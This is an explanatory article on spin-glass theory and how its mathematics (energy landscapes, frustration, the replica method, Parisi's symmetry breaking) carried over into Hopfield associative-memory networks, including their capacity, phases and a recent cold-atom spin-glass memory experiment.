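# From spin glasses to large language models: what neural network theory took from statistical physics

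## Spin glasses and the ideas borrowed from them

A spin glass is a magnetic material in which the magnetic directions of the atoms, below a certain temperature, freeze in an irregular pattern instead of lining up. The standard examples are alloys with a little iron or manganese in gold or copper. In the 1970s physicists built a mathematical theory of these materials using statistical physics, which derives the behaviour of a large collection of parts from the probabilities of its possible arrangements. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield used the same mathematics to describe a network of artificial neurons that stores memories. Parts of that mathematics now appear in research on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

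Neural network researchers borrowed vocabulary from statistical physics along with the mathematics. They speak of energy, temperature, phase transitions and susceptibility, though a network itself has neither heat nor magnetism. These terms keep their exact meaning in some cases but not in others, and judging a case requires knowing the original meaning.

### Iron in gold

In the 1950s, physicists noticed that iron dissolved in gold has odd magnetic behaviour. Above a certain temperature, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI*, the alloy resembles aluminium in that a strong magnet pulls on it weakly and the effect vanishes when the magnet is removed. Below that temperature, some of the magnetization stays. The change seemed gradual until 1972, when Vincent Cannella and John Mydosh found that it sharpened as they reduced the external field (Sherrington and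 Kirkpatrick, 2025, *50 years of spin glass theory*). They measured the susceptibility, the amount by which the magnetization changes per unit of applied field, and in a weak field it had a sharp peak at one temperature. This suggested that the atoms were changing their behaviour collectively, and that the cold alloy was in a phase nobody had described.

The irregularity comes from the positions of the iron atoms. Each iron atom has a magnetic direction, called its *spin*. At a concentration of a few percent, the iron atoms do not touch, and they affect one another only through the gold between them. Parisi (2023), in *Nobel Lecture*, explains that the sign of this interaction depends on distance: at some distances a pair of spins has lower energy when the two are parallel, and at others when they are opposed. Because the atoms are fixed at random positions, each pair has a random interaction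 that never changes, while the spins keep turning. Physicists call this *quenched disorder*, after quenching in metalworking, which cools a metal so fast that its atoms stay where they were.

### Energy, temperature and order

Theorists started from an older model of ordinary magnets, the Ising model. It puts a variable sᵢ, equal to +1 or −1, at each point i of a lattice, and assigns every complete arrangement of the spins (a *state*) an energy

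E = −J Σ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over pairs of neighbours. If J is positive, a pair contributes −J when its spins agree and +J when they differ, so the states of lowest energy are "all up" and "all down".

Energy matters because it determines how often each state occurs. In equilibrium a state s has the probability

P(s) = exp(−E(s)/T) / Z,  with Z = Σ exp(−E/T) summed over all states.

This is the *Boltzmann distribution*. T is the temperature, in units that absorb a physical constant, and Z, the *partition function*, makes the probabilities add up to one. At very high T, all states are equally likely. As T approaches zero, all the probability moves to the states of lowest energy. *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (Hohm, 2026) presents this as probability theory, in which any real-valued function on a finite set of configurations can serve as the energy and T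 is a parameter. The formula could easily be applied to neurons because it doesn't refer to magnets.

Suppose now that every spin interacts equally with every other, with a strength of 1/N for N spins (physicists call this the Curie–Weiss model). Each spin is then affected by the others only through their average, m = (1/N) Σ sᵢ, which for large N must satisfy m = tanh(m/T). Above T = 1 the only solution is m = 0, so up and down spins balance. Below T = 1 two more solutions appear, one positive and one negative, which move away from zero as the system cools, and the magnet acquires a direction. The quantity m, whose value distinguishes the phases, is an *order parameter*, and the change at T = 1 is a *phase transition*. A *mean-field theory* replaces many individual interactions with their average, then determines that average from an equation like the one for m.

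Strictly speaking, only an infinite system has a phase transition. For finite N, the partition function is a finite sum of smooth functions of T, so everything computed from it is also smooth. Hohm gives the example of a bucket of water with some 10²⁵ molecules, which freezes through a smooth change too steep for anyone to distinguish from a discontinuity. An Ising chain, with its spins in a single row, has no transition at any temperature above zero, however long it is, so size alone does not guarantee one.

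### Three spins that no state can satisfy

In a spin glass, each pair of spins has its own coupling Jᵢⱼ instead of the constant J, and the coupling is positive for some pairs and negative for others. Suppose three spins A, B and C have couplings of +1 between A and B, +1 between B and C, and −1 between A and C. The energy would be lowest if A equaled B, B equaled C, and A differed from C, which is impossible. Interactions that cannot all be satisfied at once are called *frustrated*.

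Each of the eight states violates an odd number of the triangle's couplings, so either one or three. Six states violate one coupling and have energy −1 − 1 + 1 = −1. The other two, up-down-up and down-up-down, violate all three and have energy +3. At T = 1 this gives Z = 6e + 2e⁻³ ≈ 16.41, so each low-energy state has probability e/16.41 ≈ 0.166 and each high-energy state about 0.003. If all three couplings are +1 instead, the all-up and all-down states violate none of them and together have probability of about 0.95 at the same temperature.

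| Couplings | Energy | Number of states | Probability of each at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, −1 | −1 | 6 | 0.166 |
| +1, +1, −1 | +3 | 2 | 0.003 |
| +1, +1, +1 | −3 | 2 | 0.474 |
| +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 6 | 0.009 |

Without frustration, two states share nearly all the probability. Frustration raises the lowest energy, and six states then tie for it. A large sample with many overlapping frustrated loops can have an enormous number of good but imperfect compromises, and it is hard to tell from a list of the couplings which one is best.

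### The two models of 1975

Sam Edwards and Philip Anderson turned the alloys into a model that one could calculate with. They gave up the random positions and put a spin on every point of a regular lattice, with couplings between neighbours drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero. In the version with two-valued spins the energy is

E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ.

Edwards and Anderson also needed a new order parameter. The ordinary magnetization can't distinguish the frozen state from the hot phase, because about as many spins point up as down in both. But in the frozen state each spin has a preferred direction, so mᵢ, the average of spin i over time, is not zero. In the hot phase the spin keeps flipping, and mᵢ is zero. They therefore used the average of mᵢ² over all the spins, since squaring stops the positive and negative values from cancelling.

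David Sherrington, a former student of Edwards, wanted to check the approximations in this work against a case with an exact answer. He knew that mean-field theory should be exact when every spin interacts with every other, so he dropped the lattice, coupled all the pairs, and used spins of ±1 to simplify the algebra. With couplings of variance 1/N, this is the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model, which he developed further with Scott Kirkpatrick at IBM. Charbonneau (2022) reconstructs this history from interviews and letters in *From the replica trick to the replica symmetry breaking technique*. The SK model is the most important spin glass for neural networks, where the distance between neurons usually has no meaning and a neuron may connect to any number of others.

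Physicists often picture energy as the height of a landscape where each point is a state. An ordinary magnet has two deep valleys, one with all spins up and one with all spins down. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick describe early computer work on the SK model that pointed to hills and valleys on many levels, where the system gets stuck before it reaches equilibrium.

### Why the logarithm, and what the replicas do

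The average energy, entropy and susceptibility of such a model all follow from its free energy, F = −T ln Z. Z depends on the couplings, which no one knows for a real piece of metal, but their details do not matter much. As *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* (2023) points out, two samples of copper with one percent of manganese give the same susceptibility, although their atoms are in entirely different places. The paper calls such quantities *self-averaging*, the standard term, meaning that for large N almost every sample has a value very close to the average. The free energy per spin is self-averaging, so it is enough to average F, and hence ln Z, over the couplings.

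The logarithm has to be taken before averaging, although averaging Z first would be far easier. Robert Brout gave the reason in the late 1950s, in a passage that Charbonneau quotes. Averaging Z first suits impurities that move about and reach equilibrium together with the spins, but these impurities are fixed in place. The triangles show how large the error can get. Suppose a coin toss decides the sign of each coupling, so that half of all triangles are frustrated. At T = 1, a frustrated triangle has Z ≈ 16.4 and an unfrustrated one has Z ≈ 42.4. The partition function of a sample of 100 separate triangles is the product of their 100 values. In the median sample, with fifty triangles of each kind, ln Z is about 327. The average of Z over all samples is about 50,000 times as large as Z in the median sample. Most of this average comes from samples with around 72 unfrustrated triangles, and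 fewer than one sample in 100,000 has that many, so the average of Z does not describe a typical sample, as the average of ln Z does.

The trouble is that the average of a logarithm is hard to compute, while the average of a whole-number power of Z is not. The *replica method* gets from one to the other by the identity

ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0.

For the frustrated triangle, ln Z is 2.798. The right-hand side gives 3.228 at n = 0.1 and 2.802 at n = 0.001.

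1. Take n copies of the system, the replicas, with identical couplings but independent spins. Together they have the partition function Zⁿ.
2. Average Zⁿ over the couplings. The couplings drop out of the formula, and in their place stand terms that link the copies to one another, one number for each pair of copies.
3. For large N a single choice of these numbers dominates the result. Find it.
4. Read the answer as a formula in n, and let n go to zero.

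The *overlap* of two copies a and b, q = (1/N) Σ sᵢᵃ sᵢᵇ, measures how similar they are. It equals 1 if the copies agree in every spin, −1 if they disagree in every spin, and 0 if they differ in exactly half. In general, q = 1 − 2d/N, where d is the number of spins that differ. In a spin glass, unlike an ordinary magnet, the frozen pattern is different in every sample and unknown beforehand. The overlap can still show that a pattern exists, because two independent copies with the same couplings would not settle into similar states without one.

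Parisi calls the procedure an "outrageous trick". Steps 1 and 2 make sense only when n is a whole number, because n counts copies, but step 4 lets n shrink continuously to zero. A formula derived for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on is not guaranteed to be right near zero.

### Parisi's solution and the number of valleys

In step 3, Sherrington and Kirkpatrick gave all pairs of copies the same overlap, which looked like the only reasonable choice because the copies are interchangeable. Physicists call this replica symmetry. It led to an impossible result, an entropy of about −0.16 per spin at zero temperature. Entropy at zero temperature is the logarithm of the number of lowest-energy states (ln 6 ≈ 1.79 for the frustrated triangle), and it cannot be negative because there is always at least one such state. Sherrington told Charbonneau that David Thouless, who refereed the paper, would accept the word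 "solvable" in the title but not "exactly solvable". In 1978 Thouless and his student Jairo de Almeida found the mistake. The equal-overlap choice is unstable below a certain temperature, so some way of treating the copies unequally has to be better, but they could not say which.

Giorgio Parisi found the solution in 1979. Others had already tried dividing the n copies into groups of m, with one overlap for copies in the same group and another for copies in different groups. Parisi let m be a number between 0 and 1. Groups of that size make no literal sense, but the entropy at zero temperature went from −0.16 to −0.01. Subdividing the groups infinitely many times brought it to zero. The order parameter became a function q(x), with x running from 0 to 1, instead of a single number. Parisi recalls that a referee of the first paper thought the approach made no sense but the numbers were reasonable,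 and approved it.

The function had no physical meaning until Parisi gave it one in 1983. For two copies of the same sample in equilibrium, x is the probability that their overlap is at most q. If the landscape has a single valley, apart from its mirror image with all spins reversed, the two copies always have the same overlap up to sign, and the function is flat. Replica symmetry breaking means that it is not flat. Two copies may then land in the same valley or in different ones, some close together and some far apart, and each of many valleys has a share of the probability that does not vanish as the system grows. The SK model has infinitely many such valleys. They form a tree, with valleys inside larger valleys, so that among the distances between any three, the two largest are equal. The spread of overlaps differs from one sample to the next even in the limit of infinite size, which means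 it does not self-average. Parisi writes that when he saw the first results, he thought his theory must be wrong.

Laboratory measurements give some support to the idea of many valleys. A spin glass cooled before a weak field is switched on has a lower susceptibility than one cooled with the field already on, while above the transition the two measurements agree. On Parisi's account, the lower value is the response inside one valley, and the higher value is the response of a system free to end up in whichever valley the field favours. The measurements fit this idea well, but only qualitatively. The theory assumes that the material is in equilibrium, and *Spin glass theory and its new challenge* also takes the difference between the two values as evidence that the cold material is not.

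Mathematicians have proved that Parisi's solution of the SK model is correct. In 2002 Francesco Guerra proved that Parisi's free energy bounds the true one from one side, and a few months later Michel Talagrand proved the bound from the other. Dmitry Panchenko later proved that the valleys form a tree. None of these proofs made the replica method itself rigorous, and Parisi wrote in his lecture that nobody had managed to do that. The method gave the right answer to a very hard problem, but its answer to a new problem, such as a neural network, is not a theorem until someone proves it another way.

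The SK model has no geometry, but atoms in a metal have neighbours, so it remains open whether real alloys have many valleys. In the main rival account, the droplet picture, a three-dimensional spin glass has only one pair of valleys. Chilin, Marinari and colleagues (2026) count at least four competing pictures in *On the true low-energy excitations of the three-dimensional spin glass*. They simulated cubes of up to 18 spins a side at about a fifth of the transition temperature, and replica symmetry breaking fitted their data best. However, the cubes were still small, and Parisi is a coauthor. In *Chaos picture of spin glasses* (October 2026), Wang still called the question a formidable open challenge and proposed a compromise between the two sides. Little of this affects neural networks, whose connections do not follow a cubic lattice.

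### Networks, transformers and what goes on inside them

A *neural network* is a program built from many simple units, called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the activity of each neuron in the previous layer by a number called a *weight*, adds up the results, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. Engineers choose the layout, but an algorithm sets the weights during training, changing them in small steps to lower the *loss*, a measure of the network's errors on a set of examples. One can turn a network into a spin system either by holding the weights fixed, like couplings, and letting the neurons vary, or by letting the weights vary and treating the training examples as the quenched disorder.

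A *large language model* is a large network that learns from a large amount of text to predict the next piece of a word, or token. Nearly all such models are *transformers*, a design from 2017. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token, and every layer adds another vector to it. This running total is called the *residual stream*. *Attention heads* move information between tokens. For each token, a head compares vectors to calculate how relevant each earlier token is, then adds a mixture of information from those tokens, weighted by relevance, to the stream. *Interpretability* research explains what a trained network does by what happens inside it, for example by finding the head that copies a name from earlier in a sentence, or the direction in the residual stream that represents a topic.

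### A test for borrowed ideas

A term from spin-glass theory may appear in work on neural networks for one of three reasons. Researchers may have borrowed a method, replacing spins with neurons or weights and then using the physicists' calculations to get results. They may have arrived at the same mathematics independently while working on a different problem. Or they may have borrowed only the name, without any equations, in which case nothing physicists know about magnets can be applied to the network on that basis.

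Hopfield's network is a clear case of an idea carried over from spin glasses. As Hohm notes, its energy is exactly the spin-glass energy, with spins renamed neurons and couplings renamed weights. The replica identity, however, seems to have been discovered separately several times. The Hungarian mathematician Frigyes Riesz used it around 1930 to prove a theorem about averages for G. H. Hardy. Charbonneau finds no sign that the physicists knew of this, and traces their version to apparently independent work around 1970 by Mark Kac on chains of oscillators, Edwards on rubber, and Shang-keng Ma on an electron in a random material. The word "glass" was at first only a borrowed name. The alloys got it because their spins are as irregular in direction as the atoms of window glass are in position, but there was no shared theory until physicists later extended replica symmetry breaking to ordinary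 glasses.

A result from physics can hold for a neural network even if nobody borrowed it, as long as the same equations describe both systems. A list of matching terms does not establish that they do. *Statistical physics for artificial neural networks* (Pei, 2025) offers such a list, pairing spins with artificial neurons, interactions with weights, and total energy with the loss. The pairs are not all consistent with each other. If the neurons are the spins, the energy has to be a function of their activities at fixed weights, as in Hopfield's model, but the loss is a function of the weights. Pei finds no counterpart to the order parameter in artificial networks.

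## The Hopfield network: memories as energy minima

An *associative memory* finds a stored item from part of its content, whereas a computer normally finds it by its address. In an example from *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (Hopfield, 1982), the fragment "& Wannier, (1941)" should be enough to retrieve the full reference to a physics paper, including both authors, the journal, the volume and the page. Hopfield proposed using an energy landscape like that of a spin glass. Each stored item is the bottom of a valley, a fragment or damaged copy is a point higher up in the same valley, and the network recalls the item by moving downhill.

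Spin-glass theorists had started with the couplings and looked for the energy minima they produced. Hopfield started with the minima he wanted and looked for couplings that would produce them, because the user of a memory chooses what it stores. Haim Sompolinsky, who later helped calculate how many items the network can hold, points out this reversal in Physics Today's *Nobel Prize highlights neural networks' physics roots* (2024).

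### The storage rule

The network has N neurons, and each connects to all the others. Hopfield gave them the values 0 and 1, but most later work uses spins, +1 for a neuron that fires and −1 for one that rests. At random moments each neuron adds up its input,

hᵢ = Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ,

where Jᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. The neuron then becomes +1 if the input is positive and −1 if it is negative, and it keeps its old value if the input is exactly zero. Only one neuron updates at a time.

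Suppose there are P patterns to store, and ξᵢᵃ is the value of neuron i in pattern a. The weights are

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₐ ξᵢᵃ ξⱼᵃ,  with Jᵢᵢ = 0.

Each pattern adds 1/N to the weight between two neurons if they agree in that pattern and subtracts 1/N if they differ. Rules of this kind are called *Hebbian*, after the psychologist Donald Hebb, who proposed in 1949 that a connection grows stronger when the neurons it connects are active together. Hopfield acknowledged that others had used the rule in linear networks before 1982. If a linear network receives a blend of 60 percent of one cue and 40 percent of another, it returns a blend of the two answers, which is usually meaningless. Hopfield's neurons have a threshold, so his network will most likely settle on the answer to the stronger cue.

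Caprioti, Haas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning About Learning*, derive the Hebbian rule from an energy function. Let mₐ = (1/N) Σ ξᵢᵃ sᵢ be the overlap between the current state and pattern a. An energy of −(N/2) Σₐ mₐ² is low wherever the state matches one of the patterns. Multiplying out the squares gives a sum over pairs of spins, and the coefficient of each pair is exactly the Hebbian weight. Because the overlap is squared, a state with an overlap of −1 has the same energy as one with +1, so the negative of every stored pattern, with all neurons reversed, is also a minimum.

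### Why the network settles

The energy is the spin-glass energy, E = −Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ, with each pair counted once. Suppose neuron i updates while the others stay as they are. Only the terms that contain sᵢ change, and with symmetric weights (Jᵢⱼ = Jⱼᵢ) those terms add up to −sᵢhᵢ. The change in energy is therefore

ΔE = −(new sᵢ − old sᵢ) hᵢ.

If the neuron keeps its value, ΔE is zero. If it flips, its new value has the same sign as hᵢ, and the energy falls by 2|hᵢ|. Because every flip lowers the energy, the network can never return to a state it has left. It has only 2ᴺ states, so it eventually reaches one in which no neuron changes any more. Such a state is an *attractor*, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its *basin of attraction*.

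Symmetry is essential to this proof. For arbitrary weights, with E defined as half the sum over all ordered pairs, the change is

ΔE = −½ (new sᵢ − old sᵢ) (Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ sⱼ + Σⱼ Jⱼᵢ sⱼ).

The sum over Jᵢⱼ is the neuron's input, which determined the flip, so its contribution to the energy change is never positive. The sum over Jⱼᵢ contains the neuron's outgoing weights, which had no influence on the flip. With symmetric weights the two sums are equal. Without symmetry the outgoing sum can have the opposite sign and a larger magnitude, and then the energy goes up.

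With asymmetric weights, even two neurons can cycle forever. Let J₁₂ = +1, so that neuron 1 copies neuron 2, and J₂₁ = −1, so that neuron 2 takes the opposite value of neuron 1. If they start at (+,+) and update in turn, neuron 2 first, they go through (+,−), (−,−) and (−,+) back to (+,+), and the cycle repeats. Updating one neuron at a time also matters, because two neurons with a symmetric weight of +1 that start at (+,−) and always update simultaneously will swap values forever.

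In practice, the damage from asymmetry can be small. Hopfield simulated 30 neurons with random asymmetric weights, and in 50 trials with one set of weights, every run ended in one of two or three final states. Occasionally a network fell into a short cycle or wandered close to one state. He explained this by treating the outgoing sum as random noise, which makes the network behave roughly like a symmetric one at a temperature above zero. This tolerance of asymmetry makes the model more plausible as biology, because real neurons often send signals to neurons that send none back. But the rough argument and the simulations don't guarantee that an asymmetric network will settle.

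### A network of four neurons

A network of N = 4 neurons that stores the single pattern (+,+,−,−) has weights of +1/4 between neurons 1 and 2 and between neurons 3 and 4, and −1/4 for the other four pairs. In the stored pattern each of the six pairs contributes −1/4, so the energy is −1.5.

Now flip neuron 1, which gives (−,+,−,−). The three pairs that include neuron 1 contribute +1/4 each and the other three −1/4, so the energy is 0. When neuron 1 updates, its input is

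h₁ = (1/4)(+1) + (−1/4)(−1) + (−1/4)(−1) = 3/4.

It becomes +1, and the energy drops by 2 × 3/4, back to −1.5. Each of the other neurons has an input of magnitude 1/4 with the same sign as its current state, so if one of them updates first, it stays the same.

| Distance from the stored pattern | States | Energy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 neurons | 1 | −1.5 | stays |
| 1 neuron | 4 | 0 | stored pattern |
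| 2 neurons | 6 | +0.5 | depends on which neuron updates first |
| 3 neurons | 4 | 0 | the negative |
| 4 neurons | 1 | −1.5 | stays |

With one pattern there is no frustration, since the stored state satisfies every coupling. Frustration appears when patterns share the weights. Adding (+,−,+,−) and (+,−,−,+) to the same network changes all six weights to −1/4. Three neurons cannot all differ from one another, so every triangle is frustrated. The energy of the first pattern rises from −1.5 to −0.5. All three patterns are still stable, but the network can no longer reliably restore them from a corrupted state. From (−,+,−,−) it goes to (+,+,−,−) if neuron 1 updates first, but to the negative of one of the other patterns if neuron 3 or neuron 4 does. Each pattern's basin contains only the pattern itself, so the patterns are of little use as memories.

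### Signal and crosstalk

The landscape picture does not show how many patterns a large network can hold. That number is easier to work out if we think of recall as picking a signal out of noise. *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology* (Yampolskaya and Mehta, 2025) explains this and other interpretations of the same dynamics for biologists.

Put the network exactly into pattern 1. Inserting the Hebbian weights into the input of neuron i gives

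hᵢ = (1 − 1/N) ξᵢ¹ + (1/N) Σ ξᵢᵃ ξⱼᵃ ξⱼ¹,

where the sum runs over all the other patterns a and all the other neurons j. The first term is the signal. It has the sign that neuron i should have, and for large N its size is 1. The rest is *crosstalk*, the noise from the other stored patterns. If the patterns are random and independent, the crosstalk is a sum of about PN terms that are +1 or −1 with equal probability, divided by N. It has a mean of zero and a variance of about P/N. This ratio, the *load* α, is what counts, and the number of neurons by itself hardly matters.

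The neuron flips wrongly when the crosstalk is opposite to the signal and larger than 1. If the crosstalk follows a bell curve with variance α, the probability of this is about 0.08 percent at α = 0.1. Hopfield did the same calculation for his 0/1 neurons, where the noise is stronger relative to the signal. With 10 patterns in 100 neurons, he got an error rate of 0.9 percent per neuron, so about 40 percent of the patterns should have been free of errors. In his simulation, 60 percent were. With 15 patterns, about half settled into a state with fewer than five errors and the rest ended up far away. He concluded that a network can hold about 0.15N patterns before recall becomes seriously unreliable.

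The storage rule doesn't need precise weights. When Hopfield replaced each weight by its sign, the number of patterns the network could hold at a given error rate fell only by a factor of 2/π, to about 64 percent. Overloading is much more serious, because if one keeps adding patterns beyond the capacity, all of them become irretrievable, including the old ones. Hopfield's remedy was to limit the size of the weights, in his example to three steps up or down from zero. New patterns then gradually overwrite the oldest ones, and the network retains the most recent.

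### The capacity, and the network's feedback on itself

Hopfield's estimate seemed to conflict with a proof by Gérard Weisbuch and Edward Posner that the original patterns are stable only if P is below N/(2 ln N), a fraction of N that shrinks to zero as N grows. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1985) resolved the apparent conflict in *Storing Infinite Numbers of Patterns in a Spin-Glass Model of Neural Networks*. They used the replica method, treating the random patterns as the quenched disorder.

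Their calculation needs three order parameters. One is m, the overlap with the pattern that the network is recalling. Another is q, the Edwards–Anderson parameter, which measures how firmly the neurons have frozen. The third, r, measures the strength of the crosstalk, whose variance is now αr instead of α. At zero temperature q equals 1. In the notation of Ota and Taki (2026), in *Phases in a class of associative memories via hidden neurons*, the remaining equations are

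m = erf( m / √(2αr) ),

C = √(2/(παr)) exp( −m²/(2αr) ),

r = 1/(1 − C)².

The equation for m follows from the same signal-and-noise argument. If the state overlaps with the pattern by m, each neuron receives a signal of strength m plus Gaussian noise of variance αr. The error function, erf, gives the fraction of neurons for which this sum has the correct sign minus the fraction for which it has the wrong sign. That difference is the overlap, so it must equal m. The equation m = tanh(m/T) for the ordinary magnet expresses the same kind of self-consistency.

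The other two equations describe feedback. Each pattern that the network is not recalling has a small accidental overlap with the current state, which, through the weights, pushes all the neurons slightly towards that pattern. Neurons with strong inputs stay as they are, but those with inputs close to zero may flip, which increases the overlap. C is the size of this response, in effect a susceptibility. An overlap of 1 unit produces C more, which produces C² more, and so on, for a total of 1 + C + C² + … = 1/(1 − C). The crosstalk variance depends on the square of the overlap, so the feedback multiplies it by 1/(1 − C)².

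To find the capacity, we can define t as m/√(2αr), which makes m, C and r functions of t. The load is then α = erf(t)²/(2t²r). The load is small when t is very small or very large, and it peaks at t ≈ 1.51, where α is 0.138 and m is 0.967. Above that load, the only solution is m = 0. So a network of 1,000 neurons should hold about 138 random patterns, each with around 1.6 percent of the neurons wrong, and with a few more patterns it should lose them all at once. Errors are very rare well below the limit, with about one wrong neuron in a thousand at a load of 0.10.

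Setting C = 0 and r = 1 removes the feedback and leaves m = erf(m/√(2α)), which has a nonzero solution up to α = 2/π ≈ 0.64. Ota and Taki point out that this value overestimates the capacity by more than a factor of four. The simplified equation also wrongly predicts that recall fades gradually. The overlap would still be about 0.62 at a load of 0.5, with roughly one neuron in five wrong, and would shrink to zero at 0.64. In the real network, C is about 0.18 at capacity, enough to raise the crosstalk variance by nearly half. A little more noise brings more neurons close to zero input, which increases C, which increases the noise again. Past a load of 0.138, this process no longer settles near the pattern.

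The conflict with Weisbuch and Posner came from different definitions of recall. If even one wrong neuron counts as a failure, their limit is right, and a network of a million neurons can store about 36,000 patterns. If 1.6 percent of the neurons may be wrong, it can store 138,000. Hopfield's figure of 0.15 patterns per neuron is close to 0.138, but the agreement is partly luck, because he used small networks, a looser criterion, and 0/1 neurons. By his own analysis, switching to ±1 neurons doubles the number of patterns that can be stored at a given accuracy.

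Replica symmetry again gives a negative entropy at zero temperature, so 0.138 cannot be exactly right. But the entropy of the recall states at the capacity is only −0.0014 per neuron, about a hundredth of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick value. Amit and colleagues expected the true capacity to be at most slightly higher than 0.138. Amit, Gutfreund and Sompolinsky (1987) later argued that replica symmetry breaking has very little effect on recall, and their simulations supported this. The borrowed method produced a number that simulations had only roughly located, and it explained why two earlier answers disagreed.

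### Phases and false memories

Temperature adds randomness to the updates. At temperature T, a neuron with input h becomes +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−2h/T)), so it sometimes takes the sign opposite to its input. The network has three phases, depending on temperature and load.

| Phase | Where it occurs | Overlap m | Freezing q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramagnet | T above 1 + √α | 0 | 0 |
| Spin glass | below that temperature, outside the retrieval region | 0 | above 0 |
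| Retrieval | low T and α below about 0.138 | close to 1 | above 0 |

In the paramagnet, the neurons keep flipping and no pattern of activity persists. In the spin glass, they freeze into states that have no substantial overlap with any stored pattern. The retrieval region is a corner of the diagram, bounded by a line that runs from T = 1 at zero load to T = 0 at a load of 0.138. The transition from paramagnet to spin glass is gradual, with q growing from zero, but when Amit and colleagues lowered the temperature across the retrieval line, recall states with a large overlap appeared suddenly.

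The retrieval region also contains spin-glass states. At zero temperature the stored patterns are the deepest minima only up to a load of 0.051. Between 0.051 and 0.138 the deepest minima are spin-glass states that resemble none of the stored patterns. Recall still works because the barriers around each stored pattern grow in proportion to N, and a large network that starts near a pattern does not cross them in any reasonable time. Physicists studying a magnet usually want to know its lowest-energy state, but a memory only needs a valley in the right place and a starting point inside it. Some states that partially overlap with a pattern may survive even above 0.138, where no single flip lowers their energy, but they have no such barriers and quickly decay once there is any noise.

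Some of the false minima are mixtures of stored patterns. A mixture of three random patterns gives each neuron the value it has in at least two of them. It agrees with each pattern in about three quarters of the neurons, an overlap of 1/2. At low load, each neuron's input is half the sum of its three values, which has the sign of the majority, so the mixture is stable. Its energy is −3/8 per neuron, higher than the −1/2 of a stored pattern. Ten patterns and their negatives allow 960 such combinations of three. In one of Hopfield's simulations, with 5 patterns in 30 neurons, about 10 percent of random starting states ended in stable states with no obvious meaning.

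Noise can remove mixtures without destroying the stored patterns, because mixtures are shallower energy minima. At very low load, a temperature above 0.46 removes all of them, while the patterns survive up to T = 1. Crosstalk also removes mixtures. At zero temperature, mixtures of three patterns exist only up to a load of about 0.03, less than a quarter of the capacity. A moderately full network at zero temperature therefore has fewer false memories of this type than an almost empty one, though it has many glassy states.

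### Patterns that resemble each other

All these numbers hold for random patterns in which every neuron is independent of the others and equally likely to be +1 or −1. Images and texts do not meet these conditions. Hopfield justified the assumption by supposing that a nervous system would recode its signals efficiently before storing them, and that efficiently coded signals look random. He also tested the effect of similarity by storing eight patterns, two of them close to each other, in a network of 100 neurons. When the two differed in 30 neurons, both were usually stable. At 20, their minima were usually distinct but displaced from the patterns, and at 10 the minima often merged into one.

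A small bias shared by all the patterns does more harm than one similar pair. Suppose each neuron is +1 in 60 percent of the patterns instead of 50. Two patterns then differ in 48 percent of the neurons on average, close to the 50 percent for unbiased patterns, but their average overlap is 0.04 however large the network is. The crosstalk no longer averages to zero and pushes every neuron towards +1 with a strength of 0.008 for each stored pattern. At 125 patterns the push equals the signal, and a neuron that should be −1 has no net input to keep it there. With the plain Hebbian rule, the capacity therefore stops growing with N. Subtracting the average activity before storing a pattern fixes this particular case, but real data have many correlations that a single subtraction does not remove.

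Bielmeier and Friedland (2025), in *Effects of Feature Correlations on Associative Memory Capacity*, measured the effect on images. They compared handwritten digits, reduced to 784 black or white pixels, with artificial patterns that had independent pixels and the same average distance from one another. Distance affected capacity most, and capacity rose exponentially with it, but at equal distance the network held fewer digits than artificial patterns. They used a later kind of network, in which many neurons interact at once instead of two, and the gap widened as the number of interacting neurons increased. They did not test the pairwise network of 1982, and no set contained more than 50 patterns, so their results do not show how large the effect is in Hopfield's own model.

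### Using the glass as a memory

For forty years, the spin-glass phase was seen as the state a Hopfield network enters when it fails. This phase has exponentially many energy valleys, but nobody chooses where they lie, and a small error in the starting state may lead the network into a neighbouring valley. Marsh, Atri Schuller and colleagues (2025) used these valleys as memories in *High-capacity associative memory in a quantum-optical spin glass*. The work came from Benjamin Lev's laboratory at Stanford. Lev Lab's *New Science paper!* reports its publication in *Science* in 2026 and describes recall in a spin glass as long thought impossible.

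The main experiments used 16 spins, each a cloud of about 40,000 ultracold rubidium atoms that a focused laser beam holds in place between two mirrors. A second laser makes each cloud's atoms form one of two checkerboard patterns, which count as +1 and −1. The clouds scatter light into the space between the mirrors, and this light couples every cloud to every other. The sign and strength of each coupling depend on where the clouds are, so moving them by a few thousandths of a millimetre gives a new set of frustrated couplings, and so a new network.

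To test recall, the researchers used a separate beam to push each cloud towards a chosen starting value. They let the system evolve for several thousandths of a second, turned these beams off, and read the final spins from the light that leaked out. They first ran up to 400 random starting patterns for each set of couplings and noted where the system ended up. With 16 spins, this gave an average of 51 candidate memories. Most were too fragile to be useful. The team counted a candidate as a memory only if the system returned to it in at least half of the trials after they flipped one spin.

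By this standard, five different 16-spin networks held 11.9 memories on average, compared with 3.6 for simulated Hopfield networks of the same size. But the memories were less robust. In the network the team studied most closely, a memory tolerated 2.1 wrong spins on average, compared with 3.9 in the Hopfield model. This tradeoff is hard to avoid because 16 spins have only 65,536 states, so storing more memories leaves fewer states for each.

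Marsh and colleagues attribute the improvement to how the system moves downhill. In the standard simulation of a Hopfield network, every flip that lowers the energy is equally likely, so the same starting state can end in different valleys, as in the four-neuron network with two neurons wrong. Theory predicts that in the cavity, a flip happens at a rate proportional to the energy it releases, so the system nearly always takes the steepest way down and the same start leads to the same valley. *Enhancing associative memory recall and storage capacity using confocal cavity QED* (2020) had already predicted that such dynamics would allow recall inside the spin-glass phase. The measured capacities match simulations of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick model with steepest descent but not with random descent. This evidence is indirect because the team has not yet recorded the order in which the spins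 flip.

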